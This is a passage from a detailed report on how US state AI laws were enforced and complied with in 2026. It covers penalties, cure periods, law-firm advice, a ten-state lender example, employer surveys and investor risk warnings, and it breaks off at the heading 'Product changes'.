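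When eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms teens, the company responded that its protections for younger users were "industry-leading", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted state policies to apply to the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Texas sued nine days later and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California filed suit in San Francisco the next month (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

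Republicans led seven of the eight states that sued in October, so companies couldn't assume that the president's opposition to state AI laws would restrain attorneys general from his own party. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC also reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information about security incidents, safeguards and marketing the day the states sued, each more than 50 pages long.

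### Penalties, cure periods and private suits

Some laws give a company a cure period, a set time to correct an alleged violation before the state may seek penalties. Some also let individuals sue without the attorney general's agreement.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Cure period | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation, under the state's consumer protection act | 60 days, with exceptions | No |
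| California privacy rules | Privacy agency and attorney general | $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional or involving minors | None guaranteed | No |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Human rights agencies and attorney general | Mainly damages and legal fees | None | Yes, after a complaint to the state |
| New York City Local Law 144 | City consumer protection department | $500 on the first day, then up to $1,500 per violation | None | Existing rights to sue remain |
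| Texas AI governance act | Attorney general | $12,000 per curable violation; $200,000 per incurable one | 60 days | No |
| California companion chatbot law | Injured users | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | None | Yes |
| New York companion chatbot law | Attorney general | $15,000 per day | None | No |
| Utah AI disclosure law | State consumer protection division | $2,500 per violation in administrative fines | None | No |
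| California AI Transparency Act | Attorney general and local government lawyers | $5,000 per violation, for each day | None | No |

Texas can also seek up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. Most of these amounts are much smaller than Minnesota's penalty of $500,000 for each violation of its ban on nudification tools.

Colorado's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation only if it can be fixed and was not knowing or repeated, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). This requirement expires three years after the law takes effect, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), so from 2030 the attorney general could sue without first offering that time.

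The answers in the last column are narrower than they look, because applicants in Colorado and California can still sue under ordinary discrimination law. SB 26-189 divides liability for those claims between the developer and the deployer by fault.

Private suits over chatbots could become more common. Early in 2026, lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced a model bill that would treat chatbots as products and set liability standards. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* also quoted a prediction that more chatbot laws would give rights to attorneys general or private parties.

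### What would 1,000 defective notices cost?

Suppose a retailer uses hiring software and sends 1,000 people a notice that omits something the law requires. The maximum penalty depends heavily on where those people live. Colorado's consumer protection act counts a separate violation for each affected consumer, and New York City counts one for each candidate who doesn't get a proper notice. The calculation assumes that California's regulator also counts one violation per person.

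| Place | Ceiling per person | Total for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | $20,000 | $20 million |
| California, unintentional | $2,663 | $2.663 million |
| California, intentional | $7,988 | $7.988 million |
| New York City, all on the first day | $500 | $500,000 |
| New York City, later violations | $1,500 | $1.5 million |

Most real settlements were much smaller than Colorado's $20 million. Earnest paid $2.5 million to resolve claims of actual discrimination risks, which are more serious than an incomplete letter. Greystar paid $7 million in a case over pricing software, or about $778,000 for each of the nine states. Equifax's $600 million settlement was far larger, but it came to only about $4 for each person affected.

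The closest comparison may be Tractor Supply, a retail chain that paid California's privacy agency $1.35 million in September 2025. The case partly concerned the company's failure to tell job applicants about their privacy rights, but it also involved customers' data. A retailer with 1,000 defective notices could reasonably worry about a penalty in that range, and worry much less about one of $20 million.

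Regulators do sometimes multiply the penalty by the number of people affected. When the same agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025, it based $382,500 of that on 153 people whose privacy requests Honda had mishandled, or $2,500 each, the full ordinary penalty at the time. This method is easier to apply to 153 people than to 147 million, so a company with a small, well-documented group of victims may pay more per person.

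In Colorado, the retailer could probably avoid any penalty by fixing the problem in time, which would cost $5,000 if corrected letters cost $5 each. But if its human resources manager had noticed the omission months earlier and the company had kept sending the same notice, the retailer would appear to have violated the law knowingly and could lose its right to cure.

These figures leave out legal fees, staff time spent answering demands, and the cost of changing the product. If a company's main product is its AI system, a court order to stop testing or delete data could cost it far more than the penalty. The figures also don't apply to cases about serious harm to children, such as the one Meta settled for $18 billion.

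### How likely was enforcement?

The best evidence of weak enforcement comes from New York City, because its ordinance on automated hiring tools is older than the state laws. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city's help line also misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about the tools.

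Part of the problem is that applicants rarely know how a tool affected their applications, so they have little basis for a complaint. States that rely on complaints are likely to have the same problem, although Colorado's automatic explanations could help applicants in that state.

The evidence on state staffing is weaker. Corbeels (2026) writes in *State AI Laws* that many states have not funded or hired the technical staff needed to audit complex AI systems. That is plausible, but Corbeels is a marketing specialist, and his July article still presented Colorado's repealed act as current law.

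Few public cases relied on the new statutes on automated decisions. That is weak evidence that states would ignore them, because Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions had not yet started to apply, and the Texas and Illinois laws were less than a year old. Public cases also understate enforcement, because a company that receives a demand for documents, or fixes a violation within a cure period, may never appear in the news.

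The states also made up for small teams by working together. Eight attorneys general shared lawyers and much of the same text to bring a large case that few of them could easily have brought alone. But that case was against one of the world's best-known AI companies, over harm to children. A regional retailer with a flawed hiring notice would be a much less attractive target unless the flaw affected many people or came with evidence of discrimination.

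In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) described attorneys general as moving from inquiries to enforcement. The autumn suits support this for chatbots, but there is much less sign of it for hiring and lending tools. Benesch expected enforcement to vary by region until the appeals courts or Congress settled the main questions, so a company's risk may depend more on a few attorneys general than on the number of states with AI laws.

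### Could a state penalize past conduct after a stay ends?

A state could in some cases penalize a company for violations committed while a court had paused enforcement of a law, because the pause doesn't necessarily make it lawful to ignore the law. This depends on what the court ordered, and the Supreme Court has not settled the general rule. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), a company had made a takeover bid while a federal injunction stopped Illinois from enforcing its takeover law. Justice John Paul Stevens thought a federal judge had no power to grant permanent immunity from state penalties. Justice Thurgood Marshall would have presumed that an injunction protects people who act while it is in force, even if a higher court later reverses it. The majority struck down the law, so it did not have to decide the question.

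Colorado's stay probably avoids this problem because it protects companies according to when a violation occurred. Orders in other states might not. Suppose a court blocked a notice law in March 2027, and an appeals court revived it a year later. Unless the order protected past conduct, the state might seek penalties for notices that a company had failed to send during that year. The state could have years to sue. Colorado's consumer protection act, for example, generally allows three years after someone discovers a violation or should have discovered it.

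A lawsuit doesn't protect a company unless the court grants a stay. In Minnesota, the judge refused to block the nudification ban, so violations have been accumulating since August 1, and the state could seek penalties for them if the law survives. If the courts strike the law down, the penalties should become void too.

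## What did law firms advise companies to do in mid-2026?

Nearly all the law firms that published client alerts told companies to keep complying with state AI laws until a court or Congress said otherwise. Baker Botts gave this advice in January 2026, a month after President Trump's executive order, and later alerts mostly repeated it. In May, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) told clients that state duties would remain in effect until federal preemption was "operational". Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* called preemption "a legal argument, not an operating environment" and predicted that the law would stay contested for at least 18 to 24 months.

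A company that already had a compliance program therefore had no good reason to dismantle it. It was less clear how much new work companies should do for laws that hadn't taken effect, and law firms' advice on this changed as Colorado changed its law.

### How the advice on Colorado changed

In August 2025, the employment law firm Littler suggested that Colorado employers could mostly wait to prepare for the state's AI Act. Lawmakers were moving to postpone the law, and Littler thought employers would have enough time to comply after the legislature amended or replaced it. For employers who wanted to start anyway, it suggested inexpensive steps, such as listing their AI tools and documenting the checks they did before adopting new ones.

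By late April 2026, the act was about two months from taking effect and no replacement had passed. Proskauer told employers to prepare for a June 30 start and to watch xAI's lawsuit in case it brought relief. A few weeks later, Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* said the act would not start on that date and would probably never take effect in that form. Both pieces of advice were reasonable at the time, but an employer that began a full impact assessment in late April could have lost up to three weeks of work when the governor signed the replacement on May 14.

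Firms also drew different lessons from Colorado's agreement to pause enforcement. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado’s Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling* emphasized that the order protected employers from investigations and penalties for the time being. Baker McKenzie called it a short-term reprieve that might not last. A post on American Legal Blogger warned employers not to make compliance a lower priority, even if a court eventually blocked the law. Fennemore was more relaxed, advising employers to monitor developments and perhaps list their hiring tools so they could respond quickly later.

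After the repeal, law firms focused less on internal risk programs. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* told clients to check their AI tools against the new "material influence" test, update vendor contracts, confirm that they kept adequate records and follow the attorney general's rulemaking. It also warned that this work "could be for naught" because xAI or the Justice Department might challenge the new law.

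In response to the FTC's July proposal, firms such as Steptoe and BCLP also told companies to check their public statements about their tools' accuracy.

In August, Colorado's draft rules made the new law look more demanding than it had in May. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned that the rules would create more operational work than the statutes suggested.

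### Four ways to organize the work

A company with customers in many states could take the strictest-rule approach and follow the toughest state requirement everywhere. It would write one set of notices, train one group of reviewers and treat a customer in Ohio like one in Colorado. Timothy Shields, a partner at the law firm Kelley Kronenberg, told the insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2025) that the cost of handling fragmented state laws was pushing many companies to accept the most restrictive state's rules.

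But no state is strictest on everything. Zweifel-Keegan showed in a November comparison that Colorado's law covers more tools, while California's automated-decision rules require a much more detailed notice. A company that combined the toughest parts of both would send California's detailed notice for every tool that merely assists a decision, which neither state requires.

The company would also be making promises in states with no AI law. If it told Ohio customers that a person would review any rejection on request and then ignored the requests, Ohio could treat the promise as deceptive under its general consumer protection law.

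Another option is to run a separate program for each state, with its own notices, procedures and deadlines. Customers then get only what their state requires, and if a court strikes down one law, the company can end that program without changing the others. But the company has to decide which state's rules apply to each person, keep every version current and track different start dates. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, covered employers in Connecticut had to disclose whether AI had contributed to certain mass layoffs starting on October 1, 2026, three months before Colorado's law was due to start.

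Much of the advice pointed to a single company-wide program for the requirements that several states share, with extra steps for individual states. Manatt recommended "modular" governance that a company could adapt as lawsuits progressed. Benesch suggested mapping each state requirement against the likelihood of a federal challenge, and Baker Botts gave similar advice. A company can combine these ideas well. A list of its AI tools belongs in the company-wide program because almost any law makes one necessary. If a state requires changes to a model's output, that duty should go in a separate module for the state, since the administration objected to such duties most strongly and a court might block them.

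Finally, a company can delay work on a contested duty. Manatt advised against this, warning that companies that paused California safety work or Colorado impact assessments were betting on litigation that could take years. Manatt was right about California, where the law for frontier developers was already in force. But Colorado's legislature abolished the impact assessment requirement in May, so companies that had put off the assessments saved money without needing a court ruling.

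Delay makes the most sense when a duty isn't yet in force, would be expensive to meet, could be met quickly later, and would require work that has little use if the law no longer applies. Colorado's old impact assessments met most of these conditions for a company that operated only there. There is less reason to delay an inventory of AI tools, which is fairly cheap, can take months in a large company, and is useful under any law.

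| Strategy | Cost | Main risk | Company it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | Simple to administer, but expensive if many people use the extra rights | Unnecessary work, and promises the company must then keep | One that offers the same product nationwide and makes few contested decisions |
| Separate state programs | Little wasted work, but a lot of administration | Applying the wrong state's rules or missing a change | One that operates in two or three states |
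| Common core with state additions | More planning at the start, and moderate costs later | Building a duty into the core that later disappears | Most companies that operate in many states |
| Delay on contested duties | Lowest at first | A rushed program, or penalties if the law survives | One that faces an expensive duty not yet in force |

A company can combine delay with any of the other strategies. In practice, the choice is often about which duties to delay.

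### What the common core contains

The first step is an inventory of the company's AI tools. Lowenstein Sandler, Fennemore, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon all recommended one, although they disagreed about how urgent the rest of the work was. A useful entry records what the tool does, who supplied it, which version the company runs, what personal data it uses and which decisions its output affects. The inventory should also cover tools inside software the company bought for another purpose, such as a ranking feature in a recruiting platform.

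The company then classifies each tool by use and by state. The classification depends on how much the tool contributes to a decision, and states set different thresholds for that contribution, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). It's safer to record how staff use the output than to rely on the vendor's description, because the same score can be a minor factor in one office and the deciding factor in another.

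The next step is a risk assessment, in which the company identifies who could be harmed by a wrong or discriminatory result, how likely that is and what it will do about it. Colorado no longer requires one, but California does for covered uses. Benesch considered risk assessments essential whether or not particular state laws survived. That seems right for tools that affect loans or jobs, though two pages may be enough for a simple tool.

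Companies must write two kinds of notice, one before using the tool and another after a decision goes against someone. National Law Review advised preparing both in advance. Much of the work is getting the facts right in each letter, because a template doesn't help if the company can't find out which version of the tool scored a particular applicant.

National Law Review also advised companies to name people who can conduct meaningful human review. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, listed this review among the highest-impact duties. A company needs a way to receive appeals, reviewers with time to look at the evidence, and managers who will accept a reversed decision. If reviewers uphold every one of 500 rejections, the company should check whether they are just approving the tool's output.

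The next step is to test each tool, before the company starts using it and after each significant update, to measure how often it is wrong and whether its results differ between groups. Apart from New York City's audit requirement, the main laws on automated decisions don't prescribe such tests, but without them a company can hardly know whether it is complying with ordinary discrimination law.

Lowenstein Sandler notes that Colorado's three-year record-keeping rule applies to developers as well as deployers. A company could test its records by picking one rejected applicant and trying to find the notice, the data, the score and any review. If that takes more than an afternoon, the company will struggle to answer an attorney general's demand about thousands of applicants.

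### Vendor contracts

Deployers depend on their vendors for much of this information, so several firms told clients to review their vendor contracts. Colorado still requires developers to give deployers basic documents about a tool, but McDermott points out that the new law dropped the old act's requirements that developers disclose how they evaluated the tool and what discrimination risks they knew about. A deployer that wants the vendor's test results now has to get them through the contract.

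The contract should also describe exactly how the deployer will use the tool. Shook, Hardy & Bacon explains that under Colorado's new law, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. If a lender buys software sold for marketing and uses it to decide who gets a loan, the lender would probably bear the liability unless the contract included that use.

Benesch recommended terms on audits, documentation and cooperation with compliance. In practice, a deployer might ask for:

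- test results by sex, race and age, where the vendor has them;
- notice at least 30 days before an update that changes scores;
- answers to a customer's or regulator's questions within ten business days;
- the right to inspect the tool or commission an independent test;
- the right to end the contract if the tool can no longer be used lawfully.

The periods here are examples. A small customer of a large vendor may get none of these terms, but it can still ask for the documents before signing and choose another product if the vendor refuses.

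Companies often deal with this kind of risk through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Firms described Colorado's limits on indemnities differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon said the law invalidates any clause that indemnifies a party for violations. Lowenstein Sandler described a narrower ban on clauses that shield a party from liability for its own discrimination, and McDermott said the law bars clauses that shift liability away from the party at fault. The narrower descriptions are closer to the statute, but under all three, a lender can't safely assume that its vendor will pay for the lender's own discriminatory decisions.

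Until Colorado's attorney general decides who is responsible when a vendor itself operates the tool, the contract should at least specify which company sends each notice and which handles appeals.

### Where the NIST framework and ISO 42001 fit in

Many companies organize this work around a published standard. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. In its four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage, a company decides who is responsible for its AI systems, describes what each one does and whom it could harm, tests it, and acts on the results.

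ISO 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for the management system a company uses to oversee AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. NIST doesn't certify companies under its framework.

Both are voluntary, but some statutes give companies a reason to follow them. Fryc compares these statutes in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum.

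| Law | What following a recognized framework does |
|---|---|
| Texas AI governance act | Can support a defense against the attorney general |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Gives large frontier developers something to report, since they must describe how they use such standards |
| Montana SB 212 | Helps companies that use AI in critical infrastructure meet a duty to consider such standards |
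| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, now repealed | Would have met a duty for deployers and supported a defense |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Brings no specific legal benefit |

Substantial compliance with the NIST framework may not be enough for a company to use the Texas defense. Fryc and Davis Polk's *Texas Governor Signs Responsible AI Governance Act* present it as a defense in itself. But the act lists it among the ways a company might discover its own violation, and the passage DLA Piper (2025) quotes ends with the words "an internal review process". A court could therefore also require the company to have found the violation through its own review. The passage also names NIST's profile for generative AI, so a company relying on another standard should be ready to show that the standard is widely recognized.

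Fryc also argues more broadly that courts can treat these frameworks as evidence of reasonable care even where no statute mentions them. Courts often consider industry standards in negligence cases, but the decisions Fryc cites come from other industries, and some involve manufacturers that followed industry standards but knew about a danger. A lender that adopted the NIST framework and then ignored a test showing discrimination might be worse off than one that never ran the test, because its records would show that it knew about the discrimination.

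Companies also have a commercial reason to adopt a framework. K&L Gates observed that NIST's had become a baseline in procurement and contracting, so a software vendor may need to follow it to win customers. A retailer or lender that only buys AI tools has less need for certification, and could skip it and use the framework as a checklist for the common core.

### A lender in ten states

Suppose a nonbank lender with 600 employees and $120 million in annual revenue offers personal loans in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, New York, Texas, Utah and a tenth state with no AI law that covers its tools. It uses its own model to score loan applicants and set interest rates. It also uses a fraud filter, a customer-service chatbot and a résumé screener, all from vendors. The lender makes its compliance plan in September 2026.

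Colorado's law has the biggest effect on the loan model. California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, which takes most of the lender's loan files outside California's automated-decision rules. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* explains that Colorado has no such exemption. Consumer Finance Monitor therefore expected Colorado's rules to shape AI policy more generally. Much the same would apply to a bank, because the new law also dropped the old act's limited exemption for banks and credit unions.

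According to Cooley, the letter that federal credit law requires the lender to send after a rejection also satisfies Colorado's notice and disclosure duties for that decision. The lender would still have to correct wrong data and offer human review. Adding a short paragraph about these rights to the letter would be sensible, because it would cost little and would help if the final rules were stricter.

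Lenders need to take more care with interest rates than with rejections. Colorado's law also covers offers on materially less favorable terms, if they are likely to limit someone's access to credit. Suppose the model offers an applicant a loan at 29% instead of 14%, and she accepts. Federal law doesn't always require the lender to send her the letter a rejected applicant would get, so the lender can't assume that a federal notice will cover the decision. It should identify these cases and prepare a Colorado letter for each.

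The fraud filter probably falls outside Colorado's law, which exempts tools used for fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and sanctions checks. The lender should record that it uses the filter only to prevent fraud. If its staff also used the fraud score to set interest rates, the law could apply to the tool.

The lender can tell every chatbot user at the start that the chatbot is an AI system, which would cover the disclosure duties in Maine and Utah. It already has to give notice in Illinois for the résumé screener, and it needs a bias audit if it uses the screener to hire in New York City.

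| Tool | Do before January 1, 2027 | Postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model | Test accuracy and results by group; train reviewers; draft Colorado letters; set up three-year records | Final wording of the letters; any changes for New York's lending bill |
| Fraud filter | Document its purpose and who sees the score | Notices and appeals |
| Chatbot | Add the disclosure; check whether Colorado's chatbot law covers it | Redesign for states that have only proposed rules |
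| Résumé screener | Give required notices; get vendor documents; check how recruiters use the score | California's risk assessment, due by the end of 2027 if the lender used the tool before 2026 |

The lender would test the loan model even though none of the new laws clearly requires it to, because it also lends in Massachusetts, which reached its settlement with Earnest without a special AI statute. In its note on the FTC proposal, Steptoe also singled out financial companies because their models often have to balance accuracy with being fair and easy to explain. The lender should record how it struck that balance.

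The lender could wait to word its letters because the Colorado Attorney General (2026) had to issue rules on that subject, as well as on correction and human review. Waiting to train the reviewers would be riskier, since the statute already makes clear that they need authority to change a decision. The Attorney General had apparently not issued final rules by early December, so the lender would have to finish its letters using the October draft rules and leave room to change them.

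The lender also has to decide whether to offer human review outside Colorado. Suppose it rejects 40,000 applicants a year across all ten states, including 3,000 in Colorado, and each review costs $60 in staff time. If 2% of rejected applicants asked for a review, the lender would spend $3,600 a year in Colorado alone or $48,000 in all ten states. If 10% asked, it would spend $18,000 or $240,000. The lender might still offer reviews everywhere if they often uncovered mistakes, because each wrongly rejected applicant is a lost customer. Otherwise it would do better to keep this duty in the Colorado module.

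Several events could change the plan:

| Event | What the lender would change |
|---|---|
| Colorado adopts final rules | Finish the letters and review procedure; watch for xAI's motion, due within 28 days |
| A court blocks Colorado's law for xAI alone | Nothing, because the order would not protect the lender |
| A court blocks Colorado's law for everyone | Suspend the Colorado reviews and letters; keep federal notices, tests and records |
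| Congress passes the FRONTIER Act | Nothing for these four tools |
| Congress preempts state laws on automated decisions | End the state additions once the statute takes effect |
| New York's lending bill becomes law | Add New York's requirements to the loan model |

The New York bill concerns software that automates or replaces human judgment in lending decisions about individuals, according to the State Assembly's text. Goodwin wrote in June that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, but its status late in the year is unclear. The lender should find out its status before changing anything, since such a law would clearly apply to its loan model.

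### Where the firms disagreed

The law firms' most important disagreement was about the safeguards that Colorado no longer required. Shook, Hardy & Bacon treated them as optional and thought the change allowed companies to follow clear rules instead of "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks". Goodwin thought the new liability rules were designed to encourage similar internal safeguards, because a court can now divide responsibility for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault.

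Both descriptions are accurate, but Goodwin's is more useful to a company whose tools decide who gets a loan or a job. If an applicant sued a lender for discrimination, evidence of careful testing could help the lender argue that the vendor was more at fault, and gathering it wouldn't require repeating the full annual assessment in the old format. A company that uses AI only to sort invoices could drop the old procedures altogether.

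Firms also described the new law differently. Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the old act's requirement to notify consumers before a decision no longer applied. McDermott said the new law still required notice at the point of interaction, and Zweifel-Keegan described a notice before use. Both are right that companies must still give notice in advance, although a prominent public notice is enough. A company that relied on Lowenstein Sandler's sentence alone could miss one of the law's main duties.

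Other alerts cited outdated law. On May 26, K&L Gates still listed Colorado's duties for "high-risk" systems, twelve days after the governor signed the law replacing them. Benesch suggested in April that companies could align their programs with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025. These mistakes don't undermine the firms' general advice, but a company should check the statute before spending money on a particular step.

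Law firms disagreed about how burdensome Colorado's law would be, mostly because of timing. Cooley called the burden "substantially lighter" than under the old act, while Seyfarth emphasized the extra work in the August draft rules. The two assessments are compatible, since Cooley was only comparing the law with its predecessor. Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, so companies had little beyond such descriptions to plan with.

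### Does the advice hold up if the firms' interest is discounted?

Law firms sell the work they recommend. K&L Gates ended its alert by offering readiness assessments, strategy briefings and gap analyses. Goodwin's alert carried a notice that some jurisdictions might consider it advertising. A firm also has more to lose by recommending too little work than too much, because a client may blame the firm for a penalty but will rarely notice an unnecessary assessment.

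The main advice, to keep obeying state laws, passes this test because it follows from the limits on executive orders and people who don't sell compliance work agreed with it. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* said state statutes remained enforceable unless a legislature changed them or a court struck them down. Crenshaw had the opposite incentive, since the Chamber's members generally want fewer duties, but he asked Colorado for more time instead of suggesting that companies could ignore the January deadline.

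Some firms also recommended less work than they could have. Littler told employers in 2025 that they could wait for the legislature, and events in Colorado mostly proved it right. Fennemore suggested little more than an inventory. These examples make it harder to dismiss the firms' shared advice as salesmanship, though an alert that recommends little work can also attract clients.

The advice on notices, human review and records is sound because the statutes themselves require these steps. The law doesn't usually require an inventory separately, but a company can't send the right notices without knowing which tools it uses. There is a good independent reason to test tools that affect loans, jobs or housing.

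The case for broader governance programs is weaker. An ISO certificate, a company-wide gap analysis or a lawyer's monthly update may be worthwhile for a software vendor with customers in 40 states. The lender could have its own staff build the inventory and run most of the tests, and pay lawyers for narrower questions, such as which interest-rate offers need a Colorado letter.

A landlord in Denver with 40 apartments and one tenant-screening tool needs even less. Colorado's law has no general exemption for small businesses, so the landlord can't ignore it. But a public notice, a letter template, a trained reviewer and organized records would cover most of the landlord's duties.

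## What is known about what companies did?

Companies' conduct in 2026 is much harder to document than their lawyers' advice. Large companies seem to have kept building general controls on AI despite the federal campaign, while others put off the work until the law was clearer. Public evidence rarely shows whether a particular company obeyed a particular state law, because most of it consists of surveys, warnings to investors and lobbying.

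### What employers said in surveys

The most relevant survey is by the law firm Littler (2026), which sells advice on these laws. Littler surveyed 303 people online in March 2026. About 62% were in-house lawyers, and most of the others worked in human resources. Of the respondents, 84% expected changes in workplace regulation of AI to affect their business over the next 12 months, twice the share in 2025.

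That measures expectations. In a separate Littler survey shortly before, only 30% of employers said that changes in AI policy had affected them over the past year, so many were probably preparing for effects they hadn't yet felt.

The answers also depended on how Littler asked the question. When it asked which kinds of AI-related lawsuits worried employers, 79% had some concern and 43% named state or local AI laws. When it listed AI as one of 13 possible subjects of employment lawsuits, only 32% chose it. Most employers apparently worried more about older problems, such as pay disputes and requests for disability accommodations.

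Littler also asked what controls companies had placed on AI, and gave some results separately for large employers. The last column is an estimate that assumes "large" means more than 10,000 employees, the survey's biggest size group.

| Control | All respondents | Large employers | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal policy on AI use | 68% | 79% | 60% |
| Formal review or approval of AI tools | 55% | 70% | 45% |
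| Committee responsible for AI | 45% | 54% | 39% |

A formal policy is weak evidence that a company complies with state law. It might only bar staff from pasting customers' data into a chatbot, which would not protect a job applicant in Colorado. Controls closer to what the state laws require were less common. 45% of respondents had procedures for vetting AI vendors, and about a quarter trained employees on the legal, compliance or ethical risks.

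Meanwhile, 54% of respondents used AI in human resources. Even if these included every company with risk training, more than half of them, or about 29% of all respondents, had no such training. Some may have used AI only to draft job advertisements, so the figure doesn't show how many were breaking a law.

In 2025, 38% of respondents had a specific policy on employees' use of AI and another 13% had guidelines. The increase since then is 30 percentage points if the 2025 figure includes only policies, or 17 if it also includes guidelines. State laws may have caused some of the increase, but companies were also using more AI and had their own reasons to control it.

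Littler doesn't explain how it found its respondents or how many people declined to take part. People who answer a law firm's survey probably pay more attention to legal risk than most managers do, so the true share of companies with these controls may well be lower. The sample also leans toward big companies. About 41% of respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and only 5%, or roughly 15 people, worked for companies with 100 or fewer. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about small businesses, such as a landlord with 40 apartments.

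The state comptroller's audit of New York City's hiring ordinance found far more possible violations than the city had. The audit is better evidence of what companies did than any of these survey results, but it covers only one city's ordinance.

### How many companies stopped work on Colorado's law?

No one appears to have published a count of the companies that paused their work to comply with Colorado's AI Act after the state agreed in April not to enforce it. Littler's survey does not include this count because respondents completed it in March, and Littler did not ask about the Colorado law or the federal campaign against state laws.

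Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because employers had a reason to delay compliance before any court order. On March 17, a state work group backed by Governor Polis proposed replacing much of the act and moving its start from June 30, 2026 to January 1, 2027, according to Law and the Workplace's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law* (2026). An employer that stopped compliance work in late March was probably responding to Colorado's politicians, but one that stopped in late April might have been responding to them, to xAI's lawsuit or to the Justice Department. To separate these causes, a survey would need to record when and why each employer stopped.

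Some companies delayed spending on AI governance. Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance firm Monitaur, said in March that companies' biggest mistake was putting off this spending while they waited for regulatory clarity. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) quotes him without supporting figures. Habayeb has an interest in companies spending more, but he would be unlikely to complain about delay if he had never seen it. He also cited early research that links governance spending to higher revenue and margins. That link doesn't show that the spending pays for itself, since profitable companies can afford more of it.

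### Large companies and small ones

Bryan McGowan, who leads AI governance at the consultancy KPMG, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that most large companies were building general programs around the NIST framework and ISO 42001 instead of tailoring compliance to individual state laws. KPMG had not significantly changed its own framework since 2023, despite thousands of proposed regulatory changes, and was advising clients to take a similar approach.

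If McGowan is right, this helps explain why the federal threats caused so little visible retreat. A company that never built a program just for Colorado has little to dismantle when Colorado changes its law. But McGowan's firm sells these programs, and he gave no count either. A general program also doesn't cover every state duty. A company with an ISO certificate still has to write to rejected applicants in Colorado within 30 days.

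Privacy staff often get this work because California's rules on automated decisions are part of its privacy regulations. For *State of Privacy 2026* (2026), the professional association ISACA surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. Fewer than half were very or completely confident that their organization's privacy team could comply with new privacy laws. The median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Because the survey is global and different people may have answered each year, neither result shows how American state AI laws affected companies. But the results suggest that many organizations had few people available for new duties.

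Small companies depend more on their vendors. KPMG's tests of clients' systems found third-party AI products with safeguards that were "not functioning as intended", including some that risked exposing data. A bank can pay for such tests, but a small retailer usually has to trust the vendor's documents. The retailer must also decide whether a tool counts as regulated software or falls under Colorado's exclusion for clerical tools, and it could easily get this wrong without intending to ignore the law. Zoe Argento, a lawyer interviewed for Law Week Colorado's *AI shifts compliance landscape*, expected that line to be "blurry for some time".

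### What companies told investors

Publicly traded companies must warn investors about significant risks. These warnings help identify which laws a company took seriously, but they are poor evidence of what it did about them. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list anything that might go wrong.

Upstart runs a marketplace where banks and other lenders use its AI models to approve and price loans. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) for the quarter that ended in June, Upstart warned that it might have to "modify, destroy, limit or discontinue" some of its models, data or products if it couldn't meet regulators' expectations. It might also need more manual review, which is expensive for a business built on automation. Upstart added that explaining a specific output could be "difficult, costly or impractical" because its models are so complex.

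That last warning is directly relevant to Colorado's duty to explain adverse decisions. But the problem may be smaller for Upstart than the warning suggests, because lenders in Colorado can rely on their federal credit notices.

Upstart also warned about state laws on "high-risk" AI systems. Colorado's original act used that term, but the state had replaced the act almost three months before Upstart first filed the report on August 4. If Upstart meant Colorado, the warning was out of date. Upstart might have meant similar laws elsewhere, but it didn't say in that sentence which laws it meant or whether it had changed any model because of them.

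SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, filed in May to sell shares to the public. Five months after Trump's executive order, it still named California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as particular risks for xAI, along with the European Union's AI Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). It also warned that Grok's "Spicy Mode" could lead to lawsuits and investigations over explicit or nonconsensual images.

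Palantir's earlier warning to investors about the burden of Colorado's original act was more specific than the other two. None of the three warnings is evidence that a company obeyed, ignored or avoided a state's rules, in the way that a report of a company withdrawing a product from Colorado would be.

### Product changes

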